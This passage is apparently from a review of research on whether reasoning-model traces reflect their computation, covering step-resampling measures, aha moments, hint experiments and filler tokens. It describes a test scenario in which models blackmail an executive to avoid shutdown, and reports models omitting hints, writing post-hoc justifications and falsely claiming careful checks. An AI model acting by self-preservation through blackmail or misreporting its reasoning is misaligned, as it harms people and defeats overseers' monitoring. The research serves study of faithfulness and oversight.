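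A measured advantage of 0.10 could therefore easily be noise. An advantage of 0.20 would be notable if only one step were tested, but in a trace of 200 steps, about ten would reach that level by chance even if no step had any effect. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.02 would take 1,250 rollouts at each point. Du and colleagues instead pool the estimates from neighbouring steps and look for lasting changes.

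Even moderate precision requires many rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues used 100 rollouts per sentence on 20 traces averaging 144 sentences, or roughly 290,000 rollouts in total. The traces came from the R1-trained Qwen 14B and covered ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. A problem that the model always solved would have left almost nothing to measure.

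Advantage is easy to misread because V(s) isn't the chance of success without the step. It is an average over everything the model might write next, including the same step. Suppose that at some point in the tournament puzzle, a model writes "every game removes one player" in 90 per cent of rollouts and then always answers 127. In the other 10 per cent it writes something else and answers 127 only a fifth of the time. Then

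V(s) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

The sentence has an advantage of only 0.08, even though the model's chance of success would fall from 1 to 0.2 if it wrote something else.

If the model always wrote the sentence at that point, the advantage would be exactly zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. The model has to work out the parts before it can combine them, so each of these steps is logically necessary, but each has zero advantage because the model gets it right in every rollout. A step with zero advantage didn't improve on what we could already expect from the model, but the answer may still depend on it.

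### Following one answer or all of them

Advantage tracks a single outcome, so it can miss changes among the others. Suppose the probabilities of answers A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before a step, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 after it. The step has zero advantage towards A, but it has made C four times as likely as B.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in the whole distribution. For each answer, we multiply the new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and then add up the results:

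0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.17

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The order of the two distributions affects the value. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the step first, which would give about 0.19 here.

KL divergence doesn't show whether a change was for the better. If two answers start out equally likely, a step that raises the correct one to 0.9 gets the same score as a step that lowers it to 0.1. The score can also be high when a step only moves probability between two wrong answers. Advantage is therefore the better measure of whether a step helped the model reach the correct answer, while KL divergence is better for testing whether the step changed the answers' probabilities at all.

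### Replacing a step with a different one

Ordinary resampling understates the effect of a step that the model usually writes, as in the example where the advantage was 0.08. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts whose first sentence differs enough in meaning from the original. To measure the difference, they use another model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare the answers the model gives after the original sentence with the answers in the remaining rollouts. In the tournament example, they would compare a success rate of 1 with one of 0.2.

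They applied both the replacement test and forced answers to the same traces, and the two tests ranked the step labels differently. With forced answers, computational steps changed the answers most. With replacement, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more than sentences that did computation or recalled facts.

Both results can be right. A calculation often gives the model what it needs to answer, so a forced answer changes as soon as the calculation is written. But once the model has written a plan to convert a number to decimal, it does the arithmetic in almost every rollout, so most of the effect comes from the plan. Anyone who claims that computational steps matter less than plans needs to say which of these effects they mean.

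Replacement works poorly when the model nearly always writes the same thing. If 90 of 100 rollouts begin with a similar sentence, only ten remain for the comparison, and a success rate of 0.2 estimated from ten rollouts has a standard error of about 0.13. If all 100 are similar, no comparison is possible. The filter may also treat sentences with different meanings as similar because their wording is close, such as "the answer is 19" and "the answer is 20".

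### When the model writes the step again

Models can also repair their reasoning after a step is replaced. If "every game removes one player" is replaced with another sentence, the model may still write it three sentences later. The rollout then ends in 127, so the sentence looks unimportant even though the model used the idea.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by resampling again whenever the step's content returns. They define the step's resilience as the number of attempts needed to keep that content out. They then measure the step's effect using only rollouts in which nothing similar appears later.

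One test of this used a decision instead of a mathematics problem. In the scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The test used 20 traces from each of four open models, all of which led to blackmail. All kinds of sentence seemed to matter about equally when the measure ignored whether a removed sentence's content came back later in the rollout. Once rollouts where the content came back were excluded, planning sentences seemed to matter more than the others. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision.

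This answers the repair objection most directly, but rollouts in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. If a model nearly always mentions the losers in the tournament puzzle, it may have gone wrong early or stopped after a short sum in the few rollouts that leave them out. Some of the difference in answers would then come from how the rollouts were selected rather than from the missing idea.

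The replacement text also needs to be something the model might have written at that point. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the blackmail traces that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other traces usually had little effect on the decision. Sentences with similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A model may ignore an insertion that doesn't fit. It may also ignore deleted sentences or altered numbers, because it would be unlikely to write the resulting traces.

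### Influence spread over many steps

All of these tests can miss an influence that is spread across a trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

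Testing one step at a time can miss an effect that is spread over many steps. The state after one step is the state before the next, so the advantages along a trace add up to the total change in the answer's probability. Fifty steps with an advantage of 0.01 each would raise that probability from 0.3 to 0.8, but 50 rollouts at each point would be too few to distinguish any of those steps from noise.

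## Do steps that read like insights change the outcome?

While working on a competition geometry problem, a language model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." Eighty-five steps later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Du and colleagues sampled rollouts before and after each step. The doubt about the setup did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The doubt about point A uncovered a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

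Researchers often call steps like these "aha moments", after Guo and colleagues pointed out places where R1-Zero interrupted itself with words such as "Wait". But most of them are doubts, checks or changes of plan rather than the kind of insight that solves the chessboard puzzle, so the evidence on aha moments is mostly about self-correction. A model can also have a new idea without announcing it.

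### How often one step changes the outcome

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it raises or lowers the chance of reaching the response's final answer, right or wrong, by more than 0.1. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school questions to the AIME competition. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered each problem ten times, and the researchers ran 50 rollouts at every step.

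These models are small, and most of the runs had thinking mode off. In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes a long trace before its solution. Without it, Qwen3 writes an ordinary worked solution of a few dozen to more than a hundred steps. The researchers tested thinking mode only with the smallest model and on three of the benchmarks, and they left out the longest fifth of the traces to save computing time.

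To guard against noise in the rollouts, Du and colleagues count a step only if the change lasts, they are at least 95 per cent sure that it exceeds 0.1, and they can attribute it to that step alone. When they chose steps using half of the rollouts, the other half confirmed 97 to 99 per cent of the choices. When they used a simpler test that compares each point only with the next, the other half confirmed 10 to 36 per cent of the choices.

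In simulations, the method found almost every change of 0.3 but missed about half of the changes of 0.15. When the chance climbs gradually, it also tends to attribute the change to a single step, even though several steps produced it.

Consequential steps were rare. For the smallest model, they made up 1.8 per cent of the steps in one set of test responses with thinking mode off, and about 0.5 per cent with it on. Both figures amount to roughly one consequential step per response, because thinking mode makes responses much longer. With thinking mode off, responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while many responses to easier problems contained none.

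Du and colleagues also tracked the chance of a correct answer through each response. With thinking mode on, this chance stayed clearly above one half from the first step to the last in 61 per cent of responses, compared with 24 per cent with it off. They conclude that thinking mode helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That doesn't follow, because the chance at the first step comes from rollouts in which the model goes on to write out all its reasoning. A high value may only mean that the model can reliably reason its way to the answer, not that it has already solved the problem.

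In other cases the prompt may determine the outcome. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15 per cent. With this hint, the model's verdict matched the expert's 95 per cent of the time, although its responses still included several paragraphs weighing up both sides.

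### Which kinds of step matter most

A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, sorted the steps by kind. With thinking mode off, the kinds most often consequential in correct responses were self-checks and what Du and colleagues call uncertainty management, which covers doubts, reconsidered assumptions and backtracking. The models wrote few steps of either kind in this mode, so the estimates are imprecise. With thinking mode on, computation and uncertainty management were most often consequential. Uncertainty management ranked first on the AIME problems and computation on the grade-school ones.

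In wrong responses, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that models without thinking mode often invent a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. Doubts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On grade-school problems in thinking mode, consequential steps occurred mainly in wrong responses, especially among doubts and computations.

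Doubts may do well on this measure partly because they are hard to predict. Du and colleagues prove a simple relation between a step's advantage and how likely the model was to write it:

advantage = (1 − p) × D

A step's advantage is (1 − p)D, where p is the probability that the model writes the step at this point, and D is the difference between the chance of the final answer after the step and the average chance after the alternatives. Since D can't be larger than 1, a step that the model writes 90 per cent of the time can't have an advantage above 0.1. A calculation that the model almost always writes therefore can't have a large advantage, but a doubt that it raises in only one rollout out of five could.

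### Changing plan partway through

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at whole traces instead of single steps. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model by reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and tested them every 50 training steps on 500 mathematics problems. They also trained and tested the smallest model on cryptic crossword clues and on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out. This gave them more than a million traces.

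The study looked for shifts, which are points where a model changes its plan. It counts a trace as having a shift only if the trace contains a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o also judges that the model made a real revision, such as switching method or rejecting an earlier idea. The rule will therefore miss changes of plan that the model doesn't mark with such a phrase. Doubtful cases also count as no shift.

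| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Maths | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Maths | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Maths | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

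Across all the traces from the three trained models, 6.3 per cent contained a shift. The July 2026 conference poster for *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* gives a range of 1.5 to 5.0 per cent, which matches the mathematics rows above. (One passage in the paper puts R1's rate below 0.3 per cent, but the paper's own tables and the poster agree on about 5 per cent.)

In mathematics, traces with a shift were much less likely to be correct than traces without one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report a starker gap for the smallest model when all three tasks are pooled: it was right in 2.6 per cent of traces with a shift and 16.4 per cent of traces without one. But about five sixths of those shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift.

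Another complication is that models are more likely to change plan on hard problems. Adjusting for which problem the model was working on shrank the smallest model's gap in mathematics from 18 percentage points to 8. It also shrank the gap in the opposite direction for crosswords from 11 points to 3, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A model has more reason to change its plan when an attempt is going badly, so even the remaining 8 points don't show that changing plan does harm. Measuring the effect of the change would require rollouts from just before it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe shifts both as harmful and as symptoms of instability, and their evidence fits the second description better.

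The mathematics prompt also left little room for a long search followed by a new idea, because it told the models to use no more than 750 tokens. The crossword prompt told them to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so shifts in that task weren't entirely spontaneous. The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 20 traces, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority verdict of human volunteers (a kappa of 0.79), but pairs of volunteers agreed only moderately (0.42).

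d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also set a stricter standard for an "aha" event during training. Earlier versions of the model must have almost always failed at the problem and rarely changed plan on it, while in the current version the traces with a shift must do better than average. According to the poster, between 0.45 and 2.80 per cent of the combinations of problem and model version met this standard, depending on how strictly the researchers applied the first two conditions. Some of these may be luck. With eight traces per problem, a single correct trace with a shift can be enough to meet the last condition.

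### Prompting a model to reconsider

Models can also change plan when told to. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had models answer once, then queried them again with this text added: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point in crosswords and hardly at all in Rush Hour.

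The 8.4-point improvement comes from all the mathematics traces, although the abstract presents it as the result of prompting a model when it is uncertain. The researchers examined uncertainty separately, measuring it by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. The prompt helped more when the first attempt had high entropy. In a smaller test with three other wordings of the prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5.

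Spontaneous shifts did not show the same benefit. Among the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics traces, those with a shift were still 7 percentage points less accurate, though the difference was no longer clear once the researchers controlled for the problem and other factors.

The prompt raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics by 6 points but lowered Llama's by 4, because more of Llama's answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For the models that improved, the benefit may come as much from a second attempt as from the word "wait". Comparing the prompt with a neutral follow-up would help separate the two effects.

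### Checks that a model writes and ignores

A model may also write a sensible check without using it. The True Thinking Score, from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measures how much a model's confidence in its answer depends on a given step. Suppose a model has added up the 127 games in the tournament and then writes, "Every game removes one player, so 128 − 1 = 127." The researchers alter this step by changing its numbers by up to 3. (If a step has no numbers, they delete it.) They also alter the numbers in all the earlier steps. They then make the model answer immediately with nothing altered, with only this step altered, with only the earlier steps altered, and with both altered.

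With the earlier steps intact, the model's confidence in 127 might be 0.99 after the original step and 0.97 after the altered one. With the earlier steps altered, it might be 0.70 and 0.20. The score is the average of the two differences:

(|0.99 − 0.97| + |0.70 − 0.20|) / 2 = 0.26

Altering the earlier steps as well as this one shows that the model can use this step. Altering this step alone would have made it look useless, because the addition already gives 127.

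The researchers tested three small reasoning models. In AIME traces from an R1-trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, steps scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4 per cent scored above 0.3, and 2.3 per cent scored 0.7 or more. The researchers conclude that most steps are decorative.

But 0.7 is a severe cut-off, because a step can reach it only by changing the model's confidence by at least 0.4 in both comparisons. Suppose the earlier steps and the check are each enough on their own for the right answer. Altering the check then changes the model's confidence by 0 when the earlier steps are intact and by 1 when they aren't. The check therefore scores 0.5 and misses the cut-off, even though the score is meant to recognise exactly this kind of step.

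In the Qwen model's traces, about 12 per cent of self-checks scored below 0.005, which means they had almost no effect on the answer. For Nemotron, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figure was 21 per cent. In one example, a model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", worked out the same expression to more decimal places, and rounded the result to 4.14 again.

To test whether they could make a model use a step, the researchers averaged the network's activations over steps that scored at least 0.9 and over steps that scored zero, then took the difference. They could add this difference to the activations at any step, a technique called steering. They tried it on cases where the model had given the right answer despite an altered step. If steering makes the model rely on that step, the answer should become wrong. On AIME problems, the Qwen model's answer became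 wrong in 55.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 per cent when they added a random pattern of the same size.

Steering might turn right answers into wrong ones simply by damaging the model's reasoning, but the reverse test is harder to explain that way. When an altered step had misled the Qwen model, subtracting the pattern restored the right answer in 53.6 per cent of cases, compared with 21.4 per cent for a random pattern. The effects were smaller for a Llama model, and all these figures come from whichever layer of the network worked best.

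The researchers then altered the steps before a correct self-check and chose cases where the model ignored the check and answered wrongly. Steering the model towards the check recovered the right answer in up to 51 per cent of these cases. This is fairly good evidence that these models can ignore a correct check and that changing their activations can make them use it. It's less clear how often they ignore correct checks in ordinary use, because a model would rarely write a series of wrong numbers followed by a check based on the right ones.

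*True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a later replication by the AI company Thinking Machines, applied the score to three newer models on 50 mathematics problems. The share of steps that scored 0.7 or more was 2.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, 3.0 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B and 5.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. These shares are close to the original 2.3 per cent, although the problems were easier than those in AIME.

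The share of idle self-checks was much higher than before, at 57, 55 and 36 per cent. Thinking Machines attributes this mainly to how it splits traces into steps. It often separates "Wait, let me re-check" from the calculation that follows, so the opening phrase counts as an idle check even when the model uses the calculation. The replication also tracks confidence in the correct answer when the model answers incorrectly, which happened on 30 to 42 per cent of the problems. Steps in those traces mostly score close to zero, even if they helped the model reach its wrong answer.

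However, self-checks were no more idle than other steps, so the replication gives no reason to single them out as fake. Across all steps, 59, 55 and 35 per cent were idle for the same three models.

### Why doubts can be both consequential and idle

Du and colleagues found that doubts are among the steps most likely to change the outcome, while the other experiments found that many doubts and checks have no effect on it. Both can be true because few steps of any kind change the outcome. If 4 per cent of doubts and 1 per cent of calculations changed it, doubts would be four times as likely to matter, even though 96 per cent of them would have no effect.

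The tests also measure different effects. The True Thinking Score relies on forced answers, which can miss a step that matters only because of the work it leads to. The doubt about point A might well score close to zero, because the model had not yet found the sign error or redone the work.

It also matters whether a change helps or hurts. Du and colleagues' finding that doubts were often consequential covers only correct responses. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted every attempt, including those where the model was already failing and changed plan without success. A doubt can lead to a right answer in one attempt and a wrong answer in another, so doubts can be unusually consequential without raising average accuracy.

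The evidence suggests that, on hard problems, the outcome is more likely than usual to change at steps where the model expresses doubt. But it usually doesn't change, and the words alone don't show whether a change would be for the better.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Du and colleagues tested this by asking four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to pick out the consequential steps. Each model received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and estimated how much that step had changed the chance of the response's final answer. The researchers also trained versions of the same models, which they call critics, on thousands of steps whose effects they had already measured.

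Because consequential steps are rare, Du and colleagues measured precision and recall instead of accuracy. Suppose 18 of 1,000 steps are consequential, and a judge flags 20 steps, including 9 of the 18. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 9/20, or 45 per cent. Its recall, the share of consequential steps it flags, is 9/18, or 50 per cent. If the judge flags more steps, its recall rises but its precision usually falls. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02.

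No judge could be expected to score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain some noise. To estimate a realistic maximum, called the noise ceiling, Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half, ranked the steps using one half, and scored that ranking against labels from the other. It scored about 0.6.

The best untrained judge scored 0.065 on new problems from the benchmarks used in training, which is better than chance but far below the ceiling. Training helped a great deal with responses that ended in a wrong answer, where the critics scored 0.28 to 0.30, but they scored only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses that ended in a correct answer. When the critics flagged only the 0.5 per cent of steps they ranked highest, more than half of their flags were accurate in responses with a wrong answer, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in responses with a correct one.

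Correct responses are the more interesting case, because a consequential step in one might be a real discovery. But the critics may have done well on wrong responses because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. The pattern also depends on the outcome that Du and colleagues chose. When they measured how each step changed the probability of a correct answer, instead of the probability of the answer the model gave, the critics' scores fell, but relative to chance the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones.

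This is hard partly because a reader who sees one response can't easily tell whether an idea was a lucky find or something the model would have written anyway. Larger untrained judges did better than smaller ones, so stronger models might do better than any that Du and colleagues tested.

The network's activations may be more informative. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five open reasoning models on mathematics problems that the models usually couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning. They removed as many steps as they could while the model still reached the correct answer in at least four of five attempts and the shortened trace remained something it might plausibly have written. On average, 18 to 31 per cent of the steps survived. They labelled these steps important, and labelled other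 steps removable if they had shown little influence on the answer from the start.

They then trained probes on the activations at each step to tell the two groups apart. The probes were right at least 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps by reading the trace, was right at most 60 per cent of the time. The activations at a step depend only on that step and the text before it, so the probes could often identify an important step before the model had written anything that used it.

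This comparison favours the probes in some ways. They learned from labelled examples, while Gemini had none. Classifiers that learned from the text alone did better than Gemini, though still worse than the probes. Nikankin and colleagues also left out the steps that their method removed only late in the process, which may be the hardest to classify.

A probe worked equally well on the activations of a different model that had only read the trace. That model had no access to the computation that produced the text, so the text must contain more information about which steps are important than Gemini extracted. Here, a step is important if it is hard to remove, which isn't the same as having a high advantage.

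A step's type was a poor predictor of its importance. Surface features such as a step's length, its position and the type of phrase it contained were only weakly related to the probes' predictions. Nikankin and colleagues also tried to sort the important steps by function, but got no clear result. They couldn't test whether late self-checks mattered, because they cut each trace once it contained enough for the correct answer.

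## Does the written reasoning match the computation inside the model?

A trace can fail to match the computation because the model doesn't use it, or because the model uses it in a way that a reader wouldn't expect from the words. Tests that delete, replace or resample steps mostly detect the first kind of failure. Suppose a model adds up the games in the 128-player tournament and writes "let me check the total" before its answer. If it makes more mistakes without that sentence, it was using the sentence. But the extra tokens may only have given the network extra computation to finish the addition, in which case the model needed the sentence but didn't check the total.

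A trace can also mislead by describing one influence on the answer and leaving out another. Omissions are easier to study because researchers can plant the influence themselves.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how these experiments began. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers followed the cues, but their written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

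Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace relied on the hint. As a second measure, a program searched the trace for telltale words, and three judge models voted on the traces where it found none.

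| Hint | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, by Claude's verdict | Acknowledged, by word search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
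| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token explained little of this variation.

The two measures differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Nearly every trace seems to have mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that the argument in almost half of them didn't depend on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint, give other reasons for its answer, and still have chosen the answer because of the hint. R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement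 and possible updates to the model.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because a model that is unsure of an answer may change it after any change to the prompt. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in 5,976 attempts. If about that many switches happen by chance, they would make up about 29% of the 650 switches in the table's first row. This may partly explain the low rate there.

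Models mentioned hints far less often in their final answers than in their traces. A keyword search found matches in about 87.5 per cent of traces and 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young interprets this as suppression, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, someone who labels only the final answers would often miss an influence that the traces reveal.

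*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For instance, it might describe the steps the model took but leave out what made it favour one option. Hint experiments are good evidence that traces can be incomplete, but weaker evidence that the steps they contain are false.

### Arguments that suit the answer

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for mismatches without them. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which each question reverses the other. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 99 per cent of the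 time, and one of these responses gave the correct reason that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also answered no to the second question 63 per cent of the time, and one of those responses gave the reason that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that justify an answer the model had already reached. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as showing unfaithful reasoning only if the model did much worse on one of them and its wrong answers fitted a general leaning towards yes or no on similar questions. By this standard, the reasoning was unfaithful in 13.5 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for R1 and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on.

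The order of the names might also affect which facts a model recalls, but that would not explain the unfaithful pairs in which the argument changed and the facts did not. For the typical model, these were about 18 per cent of the unfaithful pairs. Probes also showed that the network's activations partly encoded the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began. This kind of mismatch was rare in the reasoning models, though, and ambiguity could account for some of the few cases that remain, since Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of the pairs were still ambiguous.

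They also looked for illogical shortcuts in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

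The answer is correct, but the response contains no such examination. A real proof is short. If n is 3 or more, then a, b and c must all be even, so any solution could be halved to give a smaller solution, and so on without end, which is impossible for positive whole numbers. If n is 2, the same argument works with division by 3.

Arcuschin and colleagues infer that something other than the written argument produced such answers. They note that the strongest models recognised their own shortcuts as illogical when asked about them separately. This isn't conclusive, because people also make mistakes they would notice on rereading. The false report of a careful examination is stronger evidence, because it describes work that the response doesn't contain. Shortcuts were about 17 percentage points less common in reasoning models.

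### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) in Kambhampati's group tested whether the content of a trace matters at all. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the most promising one next. Each trace listed the cells the algorithm added to the list or finished with, so a program could check whether every operation was legal.

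A model trained on mazes and solutions alone solved 10.0 per cent of new mazes. Adding the correct search traces raised this to 79.9 per cent. A model trained on shuffled traces, which paired each maze with the search from a different one, solved 83.3 per cent. On a second type of maze, with open spaces and loops, the model trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for the one trained on correct traces.

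So a model doesn't need relevant traces to solve these mazes, but the model trained on correct traces may still have used what it wrote. On the first type of maze, 97.7 per cent of its correct solutions came with a valid trace, and a single illegal operation was enough to make a trace invalid. For a similar model, the figure fell to about half on problems longer than those it had trained on. Reinforcement learning weakened the connection further on the second type of maze. Accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

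Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning. The pattern would also make sense if a model can learn either to use its trace or to ignore it, but does badly when training encourages both.

It's less clear why an irrelevant trace helps. Some of the benefit may come during training, since a swapped trace is still an orderly search of some maze, and the network might learn how mazes work from it. The extra tokens may also let the network do more computation, whatever they contain.

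### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found that extra tokens can help in this second way. They gave a tiny language model a list of two-digit codes and asked whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of ten in each position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

One way to find three codes that cancel out is to write the sum of every pair and look for a third code that cancels one of the sums. Pfau and colleagues replaced these sums with a row of dots. The model solved the task perfectly with the dots but did poorly without them, even after five times as much training. They explain that a network could do this by adding up a different pair at each dot in one layer and looking for a matching third code in the next. The sums would then exist only in the activations,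 so a reader would see only dots.

The model had only 34 million parameters and needed special training on written-out pair sums. It didn't learn to use the dots when trained on examples in which each step depended on the one before. Earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit from dots.

Larger models from 2025 and 2026 do benefit from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with filler between the question and the answer. On a two-step task about the positions of letters, dots or a string of numbers raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61 to 70 per cent. On a task that required recalling and adding two facts, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet. The paper also reports a benefit for Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model,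 with its written reasoning switched off, and cites similar results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These gains are modest, but they show that large models can do useful computation that doesn't appear in the text they write.

### Results that have to be written down

The fixed number of layers limits what a model can do with dots. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed, at this token and at all earlier ones. If one result depends on another, the network has to compute it in a later layer, so a long enough chain of dependent results won't fit. Adding dots lets the network do more work in parallel but doesn't add layers. The network can feed a result from its last layer back into its first by writing it out, for example as "96", but when it writes a dot, only the dot goes back in.

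Some sums that look sequential can be done partly in parallel. The tournament sum, 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, has six additions, but a network could do them in three rounds. The first gives 64 + 32 = 96, 16 + 8 = 24 and 4 + 2 = 6, with 1 left over. The second gives 96 + 24 = 120 and 6 + 1 = 7, and the third gives 120 + 7 = 127.

Following a ball under five cups as they are shuffled is harder. The network could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes seven rounds for a hundred shuffles, ten for a thousand, and more for longer lists, but the number of layers is fixed. Pfau and colleagues list such problems among those that ordinary language models can't solve in general without writing down intermediate results, however many dots they have. The proof relies on a widely believed conjecture in the theory of computation. Pan and colleagues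 explain that when a model writes out its steps, the available depth grows with the length of the trace.

This is the best reason to expect some match between text and computation. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than the layers can hold, and the model solves it reliably, the text must carry some intermediate results. But the theory is about problems that can grow without limit, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular competition problem is long enough to require written steps. A model with dozens of layers might handle seven rounds without writing anything.

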